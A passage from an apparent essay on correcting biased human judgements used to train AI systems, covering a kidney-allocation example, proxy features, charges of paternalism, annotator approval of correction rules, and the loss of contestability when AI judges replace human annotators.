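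The people negotiating the standards would have to settle who takes part and how to handle disagreement, and they would bring their biases with them. Like any principle, the standards must also be applied to cases. But a professional standard has usually been tested by years of cases and complaints, so it may be free of some errors that remain in a single annotator's first impression.

### Correcting moral judgements

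Another approach keeps the judgements about cases and corrects them. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg propose using AI to predict what people would judge if they were better informed, less confused and less biased. Their main example is the allocation of donated kidneys, and Sinnott-Armstrong later worked on the studies of whether people's judgements about kidney patients are stable. In outline, the method has four steps:

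1. Ask people which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney and which should not.
2. Have them choose between pairs of patients who differ in these features.
3. Fit a model that estimates how much weight each feature has in their choices.
4. Use the model to predict how they would choose without the influence of ignorance, confusion and bias.

Suppose someone says that a patient's ethnic group should not matter, but the model shows that it affects her choices. She gives patients 0.1 points for each year of life they would gain and an extra 0.3 points if they belong to her own group. She therefore chooses a patient from her group who would gain 10 years (1.3 points) over a patient from another group who would gain 12 years (1.2 points). If the developer sets the extra 0.3 points to zero, the scores become 1.0 and 1.2, and the model recommends the second patient.

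The case for correction is strong because the mistake is easy to identify and she has already said that ethnicity shouldn't count. She would presumably be troubled to learn that it did. The correction changes one number and leaves her other priorities unchanged. A hospital could also use the prediction only as advice, which would give a doctor who disagreed with it a reason to think again.

The correction could fail if another feature stands in for the one removed. If patients from her group tend to live in certain districts, and the model also includes distance to the hospital, part of the bias may survive as a preference for patients who live nearby. But removing distance as well might discard a legitimate medical concern about how quickly a patient can reach the operating theatre.

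Other corrections depend on more than her own statements. Suppose she believes that heavy drinkers should have lower priority. If she thinks so because she overestimates how often their transplants fail, better information might change her mind, and the developer can estimate how. But if she thinks people are responsible for their own health, she has no false belief to correct. Someone who disagrees may call her view a prejudice, but she sees it as a matter of fairness, so removing drinking from the model would overrule one of her values rather than correct a bias.

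### Who decides what counts as a bias

Most of these remedies let someone overrule what people chose, so they can be criticised as paternalistic, meaning that developers interfere with people's choices for their own good. Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model reinterpret explicit feedback carries this risk, but they say they allow it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

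That defence works well for the gambler's fallacy, since anyone can check the odds, but it is weaker for much of the rest of the literature. Researchers believed in the identified-victim effect for years before a large replication found no evidence of it, and many moral philosophers don't regard omission bias as a bias at all. A language model trained on the textbooks might classify a parent's refusal of the vaccine as biased as readily when the parent objects on principle as when the parent is merely afraid. Edelman and colleagues extend the point to every method of correcting preferences, since someone always has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition.

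Leaving the labels uncorrected doesn't seem neutral either, because a fixed β treats a shared bias as part of what people want. A developer has to interpret the labels in some way, so relying on a judgement about values is not in itself an objection to a correction. But this doesn't show that any particular correction is a good one, or that developers are the right people to choose it.

It also matters whose choice the developer overrules. The annotator was judging a reply to a stranger, so changing the weight of her label hardly interferes with her life. Users have more reason to complain. Someone who wants encouragement after a bad week may get a list of flaws because the developer has decided that people like her would prefer criticism on reflection. The developer could meet much of this complaint by correcting the default behaviour and letting users ask for something else, at least where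 the choice mainly affects the user. This would not help with kidney allocation, where giving a kidney to one patient means another goes without.

Developers could also ask annotators to approve the rule for correcting their labels before they see which labels it would change. The rule might be that a pleasant tone should not make up for leaving out a serious flaw. Annotators would then have less reason to defend their past picks, and their approval would give the correction some authority. Developers should vary the wording and order of the question. If nearly everyone agrees, giving less weight to the flattering picks seems justified. If annotators are evenly divided, they disagree about values, and developers should not describe either side as biased.

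Such questions are harder to raise when no person gives the judgements. Smart and colleagues warn that as developers replace annotators with AI judges and synthetic data, people may lose other ways of contesting the values in a system. An annotator can object that she meant her choice and explain why. If a language model both produces the label and flags it as possibly biased, nobody can make that objection unless the developer asks someone.
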